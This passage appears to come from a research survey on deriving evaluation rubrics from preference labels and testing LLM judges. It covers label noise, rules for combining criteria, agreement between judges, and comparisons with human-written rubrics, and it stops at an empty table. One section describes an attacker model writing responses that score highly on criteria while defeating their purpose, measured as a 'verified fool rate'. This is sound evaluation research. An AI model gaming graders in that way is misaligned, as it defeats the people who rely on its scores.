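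Near-ties are probably the worst source. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found that annotators agree less often when the two images come from models of similar quality. Such pairs are likely to get similar rewards, and the early rounds draw most heavily on pairs that do.

The regression gives some protection against mistaken labels, because a reason invented to explain one mistaken click gets a weight only if it also helps predict labels on other pairs, and unrelated mistakes seldom follow the same pattern. It protects much less against a taste that many annotators share, since that taste predicts labels as reliably as a real standard of quality would. Reversed labels are an extreme case, because the error runs through every pair and adding more pairs doesn't reveal it. When Findeis and colleagues derived criteria from 324 reversed AlpacaEval pairs, instead of the usual 65, the criteria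 still raised agreement with reversed labels on new pairs from 34% to 61%.

The rule that drops a pair after more than four selections helps little. Nine rounds of 16 draws make 144 draws in total. If the rubric misranks a third of the 256 pairs, each of those pairs is drawn 1.7 times on average, so few would reach the limit. A pair that does reach it has already had several chances to produce criteria, and any it produced stay in the rubric as long as their weights remain positive.

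Knowing the label matters most when the model would have chosen differently. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared explanations that the same models wrote with and without the correct label, and found them about 92% similar on two automatic measures. But it kept only cases that the model had labeled correctly unaided, and misranked pairs are likely to include many that the model would label incorrectly.

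One safeguard is to withhold the label at first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed five small open-weight judges pairs of summaries with false labels about whether a language model had written them, then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. When they first had to record evidence on each criterion and score from those notes alone, they changed their verdicts in only 5–22%. Some of this stability may be because the judges called far more pairs a tie. The labels also concerned the source of a summary, not which one people preferred.

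AutoRubric-T2I could do the equivalent by having Gemini describe both images and pick one before showing it the annotator's choice. If Gemini picks the same image as the annotator, the rubric probably lacks something the model can detect. Otherwise, the label may be wrong. This would take only 16 more calls per round. However, discarding every pair with a suspect label would also remove preferences that the model doesn't share, as the label-recovery filter does.

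Vote counts would help more, and they exist for part of HPDv3. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced the dataset, describes collecting 9 to 19 judgments for each pair in the first two parts. The labels for images from the generator Midjourney came directly from the chat platform Discord. But the regression receives only the winner of each pair, so it treats a 17 to 2 vote the same as a 10 to 9 vote.

### Revising criteria while a model trains

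The two methods below also look for gaps in a rubric, but neither looks for them in pairs that the rubric misranks.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria to human-written rubrics during reinforcement learning. A fixed rubric can miss faults that appear only as the model changes. For example, on a question about testing for carbon dioxide, a rubric that rewards mentioning milky limewater gives full marks even to an answer that adds an irrelevant point about solubility. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers per prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. It writes weighted criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover, then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt.

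With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, this raised the win rate of a trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct model on general questions from 62.2% with the human-written rubrics alone to 68.2%. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after the benchmark's correction for length. Showing o3-mini one answer at a time instead of two gave 48.1% before the correction, so the contrast between answers seems to matter. Rezaei and colleagues use no human labels of which answer is better. This avoids mistaken labels, but the new criteria reflect o3-mini's preferences.

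In *RubricOpt* (October 2026), Chen, Wu and colleagues let the trained model revise its own rubric. The rubric has eight clauses, each stating what to prefer and what to avoid. It accompanies the preference pairs during training but is left out during evaluation. Training uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model on chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. The model then reviews its benchmark failures and decides for each clause whether the wording leaves a gap or already covers the failure. A fixed program checks the proposed edits.

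Unlike AutoRubric-T2I's diagnosis prompt, this procedure can leave the rubric unchanged. Qwen3-8B kept all eight clauses as they were. Qwen3-4B changed one, adding seven words to clarify that common knowledge counts as support for a factual claim only with an explicit source. It also tried to rewrite the verification clause, where it had found the most failures, but the program rejected the edit because it dropped part of the original requirement.

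To measure the effect of the edit, Chen and colleagues continued training the same Qwen3-4B model separately with the old rubric and the new one. With the new rubric, accuracy on the reasoning benchmark BBH was 0.25 points lower than with the old one, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 0.1 points lower. On MT-Bench, where a language model marks answers out of ten, the model scored 6.83 with the new rubric and 6.42 with the old, both below its score of 6.93 before the continued training. Some of the benchmark questions that prompted the edit were also in the final test, so the new rubric's advantage on MT-Bench may not carry over to new questions.

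## How several criteria become one verdict

AutoRubric-T2I fits a weight for each criterion, so its rubric comes with a procedure for reaching a verdict. Many other methods produce only a list of criteria and don't specify what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues measured the effect of the combination rule by changing it while keeping the criteria fixed.

### When a list leaves the winner open

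If every applicable criterion favours the same output, any sensible combination rule will choose it. When criteria conflict, the verdict can depend on the rule. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example of a rubric without a trade-off rule, where one set of weights makes output A win by 0.70 to 0.30 and another makes B win by the same margin. Both sets are consistent with the rubric, so a judge that picks A has added a trade-off of its own, even if a person also picked A.

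In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict. They applied 21 general principles to pairs of outputs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using GPT-4o to judge, one principle at a time, which output followed the principle better, if either did. At least two principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs.

In HH-RLHF, when principles such as rejecting cruelty conflicted with being helpful, the annotators' choices usually agreed with those principles, but no principle won all of its conflicts. A strict order of priority therefore can't reproduce all the choices. Some of the exceptions are probably noise, since annotators also went against 28.9% of the verdicts where the principles didn't conflict.

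### Five combination rules

Clifford and colleagues divide the work among a model that proposes criteria, a model that votes using them, and a combination rule that turns either the votes or the list of criteria into a verdict.

They used AlpacaEval, PRISM and data from LMArena, and set aside 128, 400 and 400 pairs for testing. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model proposed its own criteria, voted with them and acted as the judge, which gave 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each one, they selected 30 criteria by their effect on the majority vote and compared five rules:

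- A judge reads the prompt, both outputs and the whole list, and answers A or B.
- A majority vote counts the votes and ignores criteria that don't apply.
- A priority vote follows the applicable criterion with the highest accuracy on the training pairs.
- A decision tree checks one criterion's vote at a time. Each result determines which vote it checks next, until it reaches a verdict.
- Boosted trees add up the results of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

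Suppose the user who asked about the necklace also wanted an answer of no more than 60 words. Output A is the 356-word answer and output B is the 53-word one. The accuracies below are invented.

| Criterion | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the user's word limit | 90% | B |
| Gives concrete factors to consider | 68% | A |
| Has a clear structure | 64% | A |
| Explains its reasons | 61% | A |
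| Avoids padding | 58% | B |

A wins the majority vote by three to two, but B wins the priority vote. A judge might choose either, and a reader couldn't tell why from the list.

The better verdict depends on how much the criteria differ in accuracy. If the criteria made errors independently, and A and B were equally likely to win beforehand, the best rule would weight each vote by ln( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) ). The votes for B would then total 2.52 and those for A 1.78, so B should win. If the word-limit criterion were only 75% accurate, B's total would fall to 1.42 and A should win, but the priority vote would still go to B. But real criteria don't make independent errors. Long answers tend to contain factors, structure and reasons together, so the majority vote may be counting one quality three times.

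### Similar accuracy, different verdicts

The table shows results on the test pairs, in percent, averaged over the 18 combinations. ICAI+ is the refined version of Inverse Constitutional AI. The 95% margins of error are about 2 to 3 points for accuracy and 4 to 6 for agreement.

| Combination rule | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
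| Judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Boosted trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With the original ICAI criteria, the judge was less than four percentage points more accurate than the majority vote, but the two gave different verdicts on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them must be right whenever they differ, so the judge alone was right on 15.2% of all pairs and the majority vote alone on 11.4%.

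The judge may also have received more information. The printed voting prompt has places for the two outputs and the criteria, but not for the user's request. Unless the outputs included the request, the voting model had no access to requirements such as a word limit. Overfitting also hurt the majority vote more. Its accuracy fell 8.8 points from the training pairs to the test pairs, compared with 1.9 points for the judge.

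Results from other studies differ on how much the rule for combining scores affects accuracy. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed and compared four ways of weighting and grouping the scores. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and by 1.9 points with Llama 3.1 405B. But in *Support Vector Rubrics* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), replacing learned weights with equal ones lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A likely reason is that Sun and colleagues learned their weights from about 35,000 labelled pairs, whereas in the basic scheme of Qian and colleagues a model rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5.

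### How ICAI+ filters and rewrites criteria

ICAI+ tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled training pairs. It drops a criterion that applies to fewer than 2–4% of them, depending on the set-up. Once a criterion has cast more than four votes, ICAI+ also drops it if its accuracy is below 55% (60% in one set-up). This accuracy check saves calls but is rough, because a criterion with a true accuracy of 70% has a 16% chance of being eliminated for getting at most two of its first five votes right.

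Criteria that do only slightly better than the minimum, typically with an accuracy of 55–65%, go back to the model that proposed them. The model receives pairs on which the criterion gave the wrong verdict and pairs on which it gave the right one, and must add a condition or an exception that corrects the errors without changing the correct verdicts. One criterion revised this way rewards specific details about features, except when the user asks for brevity. The rewritten criterion must pass the same tests. The process continues until there are 50 criteria, and the selection step then picks 30 of them.

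In a separate comparison, rewritten criteria gave a more accurate majority vote than criteria that had passed the filter unchanged, so the improvement doesn't come from filtering alone.

Refining the criteria raised the majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 points and the judge's by only 1.0. The majority vote beat the judge in none of the 18 combinations with the original criteria, but in seven with the refined ones. Most of the judge's remaining lead comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. Without it, the majority vote averages 66.1% and the judge 66.0%.

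Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge had been using its own preferences to compensate for vague or incomplete criteria. Once a criterion includes its exceptions, a majority vote can reflect them too. The judge and the majority vote still disagree on more than a fifth of pairs, so the refined lists don't settle every conflict.

### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

A large enough decision tree can represent any combination rule, but the trees did worse than a simple count because a tree has no running total. To be certain that A has a majority of 29 votes, one must find at least 15 votes for A, and these can be any 15. Someone counting votes only has to remember the total so far, but a tree needs separate branches for the many different ways of reaching 15.

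Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 16,384 (2^14) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of 29 criteria exactly. It needs at most 59 to reproduce a priority vote, because it can check the criteria in order and stop at the first one that applies. With at most 800 training pairs, a tree with thousands of endpoints would mostly fit noise and be too large for anyone to read.

Small trees therefore tend to behave like priority votes. With the refined criteria, the decision tree gave the same verdict as the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs. Boosted trees can approximate a count by adding up many small trees, and they agreed with the majority vote on 89.9%.

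### Whether another model applies a criterion the same way

All of these rules except the judge start from votes, which also depend on the model casting them. To measure this, Clifford and colleagues took ten criteria from each model and had all six models vote with them. Two models agreed on whether an original ICAI criterion applied 82.8% of the time. When both marked it as applicable, they favoured the same output 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0%, but its tables show that this figure is for the refined criteria, so refinement made almost no difference to this agreement.

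When a model voted twice with the same criteria, it favoured the same output only 80.5% of the time on average. Much of the disagreement between models may therefore come from each model's own inconsistency. GPT-5.4-nano also lowers the average agreement between models. DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78–80% of votes, close to the 80.5% average for a single model voting twice.

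One possible cause of the instability is that the voting prompt presents several criteria at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the output being judged stays the same. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o marked 80% of the requirements as met for a set of responses, while GPT-5.1 marked 55%. When the judges checked one requirement at a time and reasoned before answering, the largest gap between three judges fell from 25 points to 12.

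The wording of the criteria also matters. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had five open-weight models apply 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one dissented in over 85% of them. Telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement, but which methods worked depended on the rule.

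Newer judges still differ. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges checked the same responses against the same yes-or-no criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of them, GPT-OSS-120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%.

Rubrics can nevertheless improve the accuracy of judges that had no part in deriving them, and those in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* did. Sun and colleagues have the strongest evidence. They derived a bank of criteria with GPT-OSS-120B, froze it and gave it to four other judges. On RubricBench, whose pairs were chosen to be hard for judges, GPT-OSS-120B and the other four scored 55.2–63.7% without a rubric and 77.4–82.8% with the bank. On three more ordinary benchmarks, the bank raised GPT-OSS-120B's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

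In that experiment, a small trained network picked six criteria for each prompt and fixed weights combined the judges' verdicts, so the judges didn't have to decide how to combine the criteria. Differences between judges on single criteria may also partly cancel out in the sum. The result shows that criteria can transfer well together with their combination rule, which most derived rubrics don't provide.

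### The judge's share of the accuracy

Some of the accuracy that researchers attribute to a rubric comes from the judge. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.1 derived very different criteria from PRISM. GPT-4o-mini's first ten include giving more detailed cleaning steps, advising on cash flow and not mentioning earlier failures with recipes, while DeepSeek V3.1's include focusing on personal relationships and staying in character. Yet the two judges matched 66.0% and 65.7% of the test labels, respectively. A criterion about failed recipes can't help with most conversations, so the judge must often have relied on something else. GPT-4o-mini's majority vote, which could use only the listed criteria, reached 60.8%.

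Clifford and colleagues didn't test the judges without a list, so their results can't show how large the judge's share is. The gap between the judge and the majority vote doesn't measure it either, because a model also casts the votes and its own preferences can influence them.

A judge that fills in missing priorities may not choose the annotators' priorities. Buyl and colleagues ranked their principles by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to conflicts between them, counting each conflict as a win for the principle that agreed with the choice. They made one ranking from the human labels and one from each model's own choices. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's ranking reversed the human order for 35% of the pairs of principles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for 37% and DeepSeek-V3's for 53%. A random ranking would reverse about half. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 16–25%. These models are from 2024, and GPT-4o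 also decided which output each principle favoured, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges.

If a judge and a fixed rule disagree on a pair, the list of criteria may lack a priority or an exception, or a criterion may be too vague to apply consistently. Clifford and colleagues propose that people inspect such pairs and revise the criteria before anyone uses them to train a model.

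## Testing whether derived criteria measure what they claim

A criterion can predict preference labels without measuring the quality it names. Suppose a judge gives long answers high scores for "explains its reasons", whether or not they contain any reasons. If annotators also tend to choose long answers, the criterion's scores will match many of their labels, even on new pairs. Someone reading the rubric will wrongly conclude that the annotators wanted reasons.

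People who design exams and questionnaires call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what its name suggests. A judge that only counted words would be perfectly reliable, but its scores would be a poor measure of reasoning.

The label-recovery filter shows only that a judge following a criterion can reproduce a label that the model knew when it wrote the criterion. A more convincing check would test whether a judge is more accurate on new pairs with the rubric than without it, whether other judges reach similar scores with it, whether a response can score well just by imitating the quality being measured, and whether the rubric leaves out something important.

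### The four tests in PReMISE

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) tested rubrics from six methods on four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and a set of expert questions from LMArena. Four methods, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ, derive criteria from labels. CritiQ was built to find criteria for the quality of training data. AgentEval uses no labels and writes criteria from a description of the task. The sixth method, also called PReMISE, is the paper's own. It has a model list 5 to 15 differences between the responses in each of 1,000 pairs, then merges two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other, which leaves about 20 criteria.

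The first test is whether the criteria are well formed. Three language models check whether each criterion measures one thing, avoids contradicting itself, can be judged from the conversation, is concrete enough to apply, and makes clear when it applies. "Helpful, accurate and safe" would fail the first of these checks because it measures three things. A rubric's score is the average number of these five properties that its criteria have. But Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that merging several criteria into one raised a rubric's average relevance score, because the merged criterion relates to more of the task.

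The second test, reliability, has three parts. In one, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-235B score the same 500 pairs on every criterion, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how well they agree:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned at random. α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two judges mark ten answers as pass or fail and disagree on one. If they agree on four passes and five fails, α is 0.81. If the nine answers they agree on are all passes, α is 0, because judges who pass nearly everything would agree that often by chance.

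The other two parts use only DeepSeek-V3. It judges each pair five times, and the flip rate is the share of pairs on which at least one run differs from the majority verdict. It also scores the pairs under five rewordings of each criterion to test whether the results stay in the same order.

The third test measures how well the rubric fits preferences. A judge uses the rubric on up to 3,000 new pairs per dataset, and its verdict on each is the majority of five runs. On UltraFeedback, repeated sampling with the same PReMISE rubric corrected about 60% of the pairs that a judge got wrong in a single run. A researcher who had edited the rubric between the two runs could easily have credited the edit with the improvement.

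The last test looks for poor responses that score well. For each criterion, Kimi-K2-Thinking makes 500 attempts at a response that appears to satisfy the criterion but defeats its purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scores each attempt from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 7, Mistral-Large-3, which isn't given the score, classifies the response as either an exploit or a good response. The "verified fool rate" is the share of all attempts that score at least 7 and are classified as exploits.

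### No method does best on every test

The table averages the results over the four datasets. Held-out accuracy is also an average over three judges (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B) and two prompts.

| Method | Well formed (0–5) | α between judges | Verdicts that flip | Verified fool rate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
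| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| ICAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.53 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |

High agreement between judges doesn't mean that criteria are hard to exploit. Judges agree about equally well on AgentEval's and ICAI's criteria, but ICAI's are much easier to exploit. Judges agree least on Auto-Rubric's criteria, which are the hardest to exploit.

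Auto-Rubric has the best results in three columns, possibly because its criteria rarely apply. On UltraFeedback, each criterion applied to an average of 3% of prompts, so a typical prompt had fewer than one applicable criterion out of 20. Such a rubric gives an attacker little to exploit and can seldom change a verdict. The themes in Xie and colleagues' own version applied to most pairs, so the rubrics that Roy and colleagues obtained from the method must be quite different.

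Alpha also depends heavily on the dataset. For the PReMISE rubrics it was 0.30 on the LMArena questions and 0.72 on HH-RLHF, a larger difference than the table shows between methods. An alpha of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without another rubric's alpha on the same pairs.

AgentEval used no labels, yet its rubrics were as accurate as those from AutoRule and CritiQ. This is perhaps the result that most weakens the case for deriving criteria from labels.

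### The same judges without a rubric

The accuracies in the table are less impressive when compared with the judges' unaided accuracy, which the paper reports only in its appendix. The table below uses the simpler of the two prompts, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one verdict.

| Rubric | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| AgentEval | 67.1 | 70.2 | 66.1 |
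| Auto-Rubric | 68.1 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| AutoRule | 68.4 | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| CritiQ | 67.9 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| ICAI | 67.4 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PReMISE | 65.2 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| PReMISE, criteria removed | 68.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |

The largest gain from any rubric is 0.8 points. Averaged over the three judges, accuracy is 68.2% without a rubric and 68.3% with the best one, the version of PReMISE in the last row. Each figure is an average over four datasets, and the margin of error on a single dataset is one to two points, so there is no good evidence that any of these rubrics helped.

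Results are no better with the other prompt, which makes the judge score every criterion before giving its verdict. Qwen3-32B was more accurate without a rubric (68.7%) than with any rubric, and Kimi K2.5 scored 70.5% without a rubric, equal to its best result with one. DeepSeek-V3 often gave no usable answer to this prompt without a rubric, so its accuracy without one can't serve as a baseline.

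The criteria do contain some information about the labels. When Roy and colleagues fitted a regression to DeepSeek-V3's scores on the criteria alone, it predicted between 61% and 70% of the labels, depending on the method. The most likely explanation is that the judges already assess most of what the criteria describe. If so, a person may still learn something from the rubric, even though the judge doesn't.

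These results are less favourable than several earlier ones. Qwen3-32B gained 6.7 points from Auto-Rubric when Xie and colleagues tested it on RewardBench 2, but it gained nothing here. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different pairs and very different versions of the rubric, but they show that a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence for a gain on another.

### Removing criteria and rewriting them

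The original PReMISE rubrics made every judge 2.4 to 2.8 points worse. The method had favoured criteria that captured many differences between outputs without checking which output people preferred.

The first repair scores the chosen and rejected outputs on each criterion and keeps the criterion only if the chosen output scores higher often enough. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6) after accounting for the grouping of results by judge, prompt and dataset, or by 3.6 points as a plain average. Either way, the repair mostly returned the judges to the accuracy they had without a rubric.

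Most of the gain comes from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model. With the simpler prompt, the repair added an average of 7.8 points on UltraFeedback but only 1.0 on the three datasets with human labels. The repair also made the rubric slightly worse on other tests. The score for well-formed criteria fell from 4.21 to 3.83, and alpha fell from 0.53 to 0.50.

The second repair rewrites criteria to make them harder to exploit. A model receives cases that a criterion handled well or badly and chooses from seven kinds of edit. For instance, it can state when the criterion applies, list superficial features that earn no credit, or cap the score of a response that fails an essential requirement. Roy and colleagues accept an edit only if it lowers the fool rate on separate data without reducing reliability on that data.

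Rewriting reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the condition on reliability, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, and alpha fell to 0.488. Accuracy on new preference pairs stayed at about 65% in both cases. Criteria can evidently become harder to game without predicting people's choices any better.

These rates depend on how well Mistral-Large-3 recognises exploits. Roy and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three human annotators on 42 high-scoring responses, 25 from the attacker and 17 ordinary ones. The model flagged 22 as exploits, and a majority of the annotators agreed on 16, a precision of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true precision could plausibly be from about 52% to 87%. The model also missed three of the 19 exploits that the majority identified.

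The annotators judged six of the attacker's 25 responses to be good, so a high score for an attempted exploit isn't always a mistake by the judge. Roy and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might succeed more often. But the rate could also be too high because the verifier raises false alarms. The ten-point fall is probably more trustworthy than either percentage, if the verifier makes similar mistakes before and after rewriting.

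### More agreement between judges, but not with people

Developers often treat disagreement between judges as a sign that a rubric needs clearer wording. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five recent judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They split existing annotation guidelines into separate criteria, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. They used human labels only to evaluate the result.

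On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, agreement between the judges, measured by alpha, rose by 0.069 from 0.577. As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other criteria, which produced almost none of this increase. Clarifying the disputed criteria therefore made the judges more consistent with one another, but their rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

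The editor had to choose one reading of each ambiguous criterion, and nothing in the procedure favoured the reading the human raters had used. The same problem would arise with derived criteria if a developer clarified them without consulting the labels.

How far judges agree with people also depends on what they judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares agreement between people and five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, with agreement among people. The models reached 88% of the human level on factual questions about culture, but only 58% and 66% with two subjective rubrics. Preference labels often concern subjective qualities, so derived criteria are most useful for judging these qualities, but agreement between judges is also least informative there.

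### Model-written and human-written rubrics

None of the tests so far would reliably reveal a missing criterion. One way to find one is to compare a rubric with one that experts wrote for the same request. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets for this purpose. They kept pairs with complicated instructions, pairs whose rejected answer looked better on the surface (for example, because it was at least 1.5 times as long), and pairs on which judge models reasoned badly.

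For each instruction, two annotators each wrote a rubric independently, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their rubrics. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Each judge then compared the answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of human labels that each judge matched.

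| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Judges were 22.1 to 28.3 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed around 57% even as it used more model-written rubrics, but it reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

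Model-written rubrics can omit criteria that human rubrics include. For example, when a user asks what 120,000 will amount to in savings over 30 years without giving an interest rate, the human rubric rewards asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total scores higher. Omissions reduced agreement with the labels especially on safety questions, where Gemini 3 Flash matched only 25–29% of labels with model-written rubrics and 89–91% with human ones.

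Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with human ones. Five rubric-writing methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, since a short human list may omit a sensible criterion. If a method writes 15 criteria and the human rubric has five, about two-thirds will be unmatched even if the method finds all five and repeats none. Other measures of similarity are cruder. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) lists several in current use, including overlap in wording, which would penalise a good paraphrase.

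The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead models. More importantly, the models wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, so RubricBench measures how well a model can guess the right criteria and provides little evidence of how well it can derive them from labels.

Sun and colleagues compared criteria derived from about 35,000 labelled pairs with human rubrics and with rubrics that the judge wrote itself, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in every case. The derived criteria came within 0.3 points of the human rubrics, while the judge's own rubrics trailed by 24.1. The derived criteria did slightly better than the human ones on chat and worse on safety, where the right verdict can depend on rare distinctions about when to refuse. Labels can therefore supply most of what a model misses when it writes its own rubrics, at least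 with this many pairs and learned weights. The experiment doesn't show that a few hundred pairs would be enough.

Human rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. Even with them, the best judge disagreed with about 15% of the labels. In some cases the judge identified an answer as failing an essential requirement and chose it anyway, which is partly a problem with the combination rule.

The experts' priorities may also be questionable. Aich and colleagues adapted the content validity ratio, a measure from 1975 of how many members of a panel consider an item essential:

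CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the panel size and n is the number of "essential" votes. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and unanimous approval gives 1. Among 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks, ten tended to give more weight to criteria that the panel rated less essential. However, GPT-5.5 played all five members of each panel, so the finding shows that the experts' weights conflicted with GPT-5.5's votes, and the experts may have been right.

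### Teaching a judge to reject a bad rubric

A judge can do worse with a poor rubric than with none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small judges, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on hard pairs from RM-Bench, where the rejected answer is the more polished one. The original models wrote five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad one (rated 1 or 2).

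| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

The random rubrics make little difference on average because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancel out. These effects are partly built into the comparison. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one, so a rubric that pointed to the wrong answer would tend to get a low rating. The table is still good evidence that these judges follow rubrics, even when doing so leads them to worse verdicts than they would reach without one.

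Kawabata and Sugawara therefore train the judge to decide whether a rubric is worth following. They first measure how strongly the untrained model favours the chosen answer:

m = log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)

They compute this margin without a rubric and again with each of 16 candidate rubrics. A helpful rubric must make the margin positive and higher than it was without a rubric. If the model gave the chosen answer a 40% probability without a rubric, a rubric that raises this to 55% counts as helpful, but one that raises it to only 48% doesn't. A misleading rubric must make the margin negative and lower than it was without a rubric. This improves on an ordinary label-recovery filter, which credits a rubric for verdicts the judge would have reached without it.

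The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair then serve as training examples. One copy of the model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The other learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. If it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 74.7% after ordinary training without rubrics, 75.6% when it also used its own untrained rubrics, and 78.5% with C2. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens, but it still led by about two points on RewardBench when the ordinary judge got the same budget for repeated verdicts, so the extra computing doesn't explain the whole gain. C2 was much less sensitive to bad rubrics. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%.

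Better rubrics helped Tulu3-8B more than learning to reject rubrics did. Its average rose from 55.0% to 58.3% with C2, but to 70.4% when the ordinary judge used rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B. When 90% of the rubrics were good, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge, probably because it rejected some useful ones.

Like the label-recovery filter, C2 can't distinguish a misleading rubric from a mistaken or unusual label, so the judge may learn to reject some sound rubrics.

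### What each check can establish

| Check | What a good result supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
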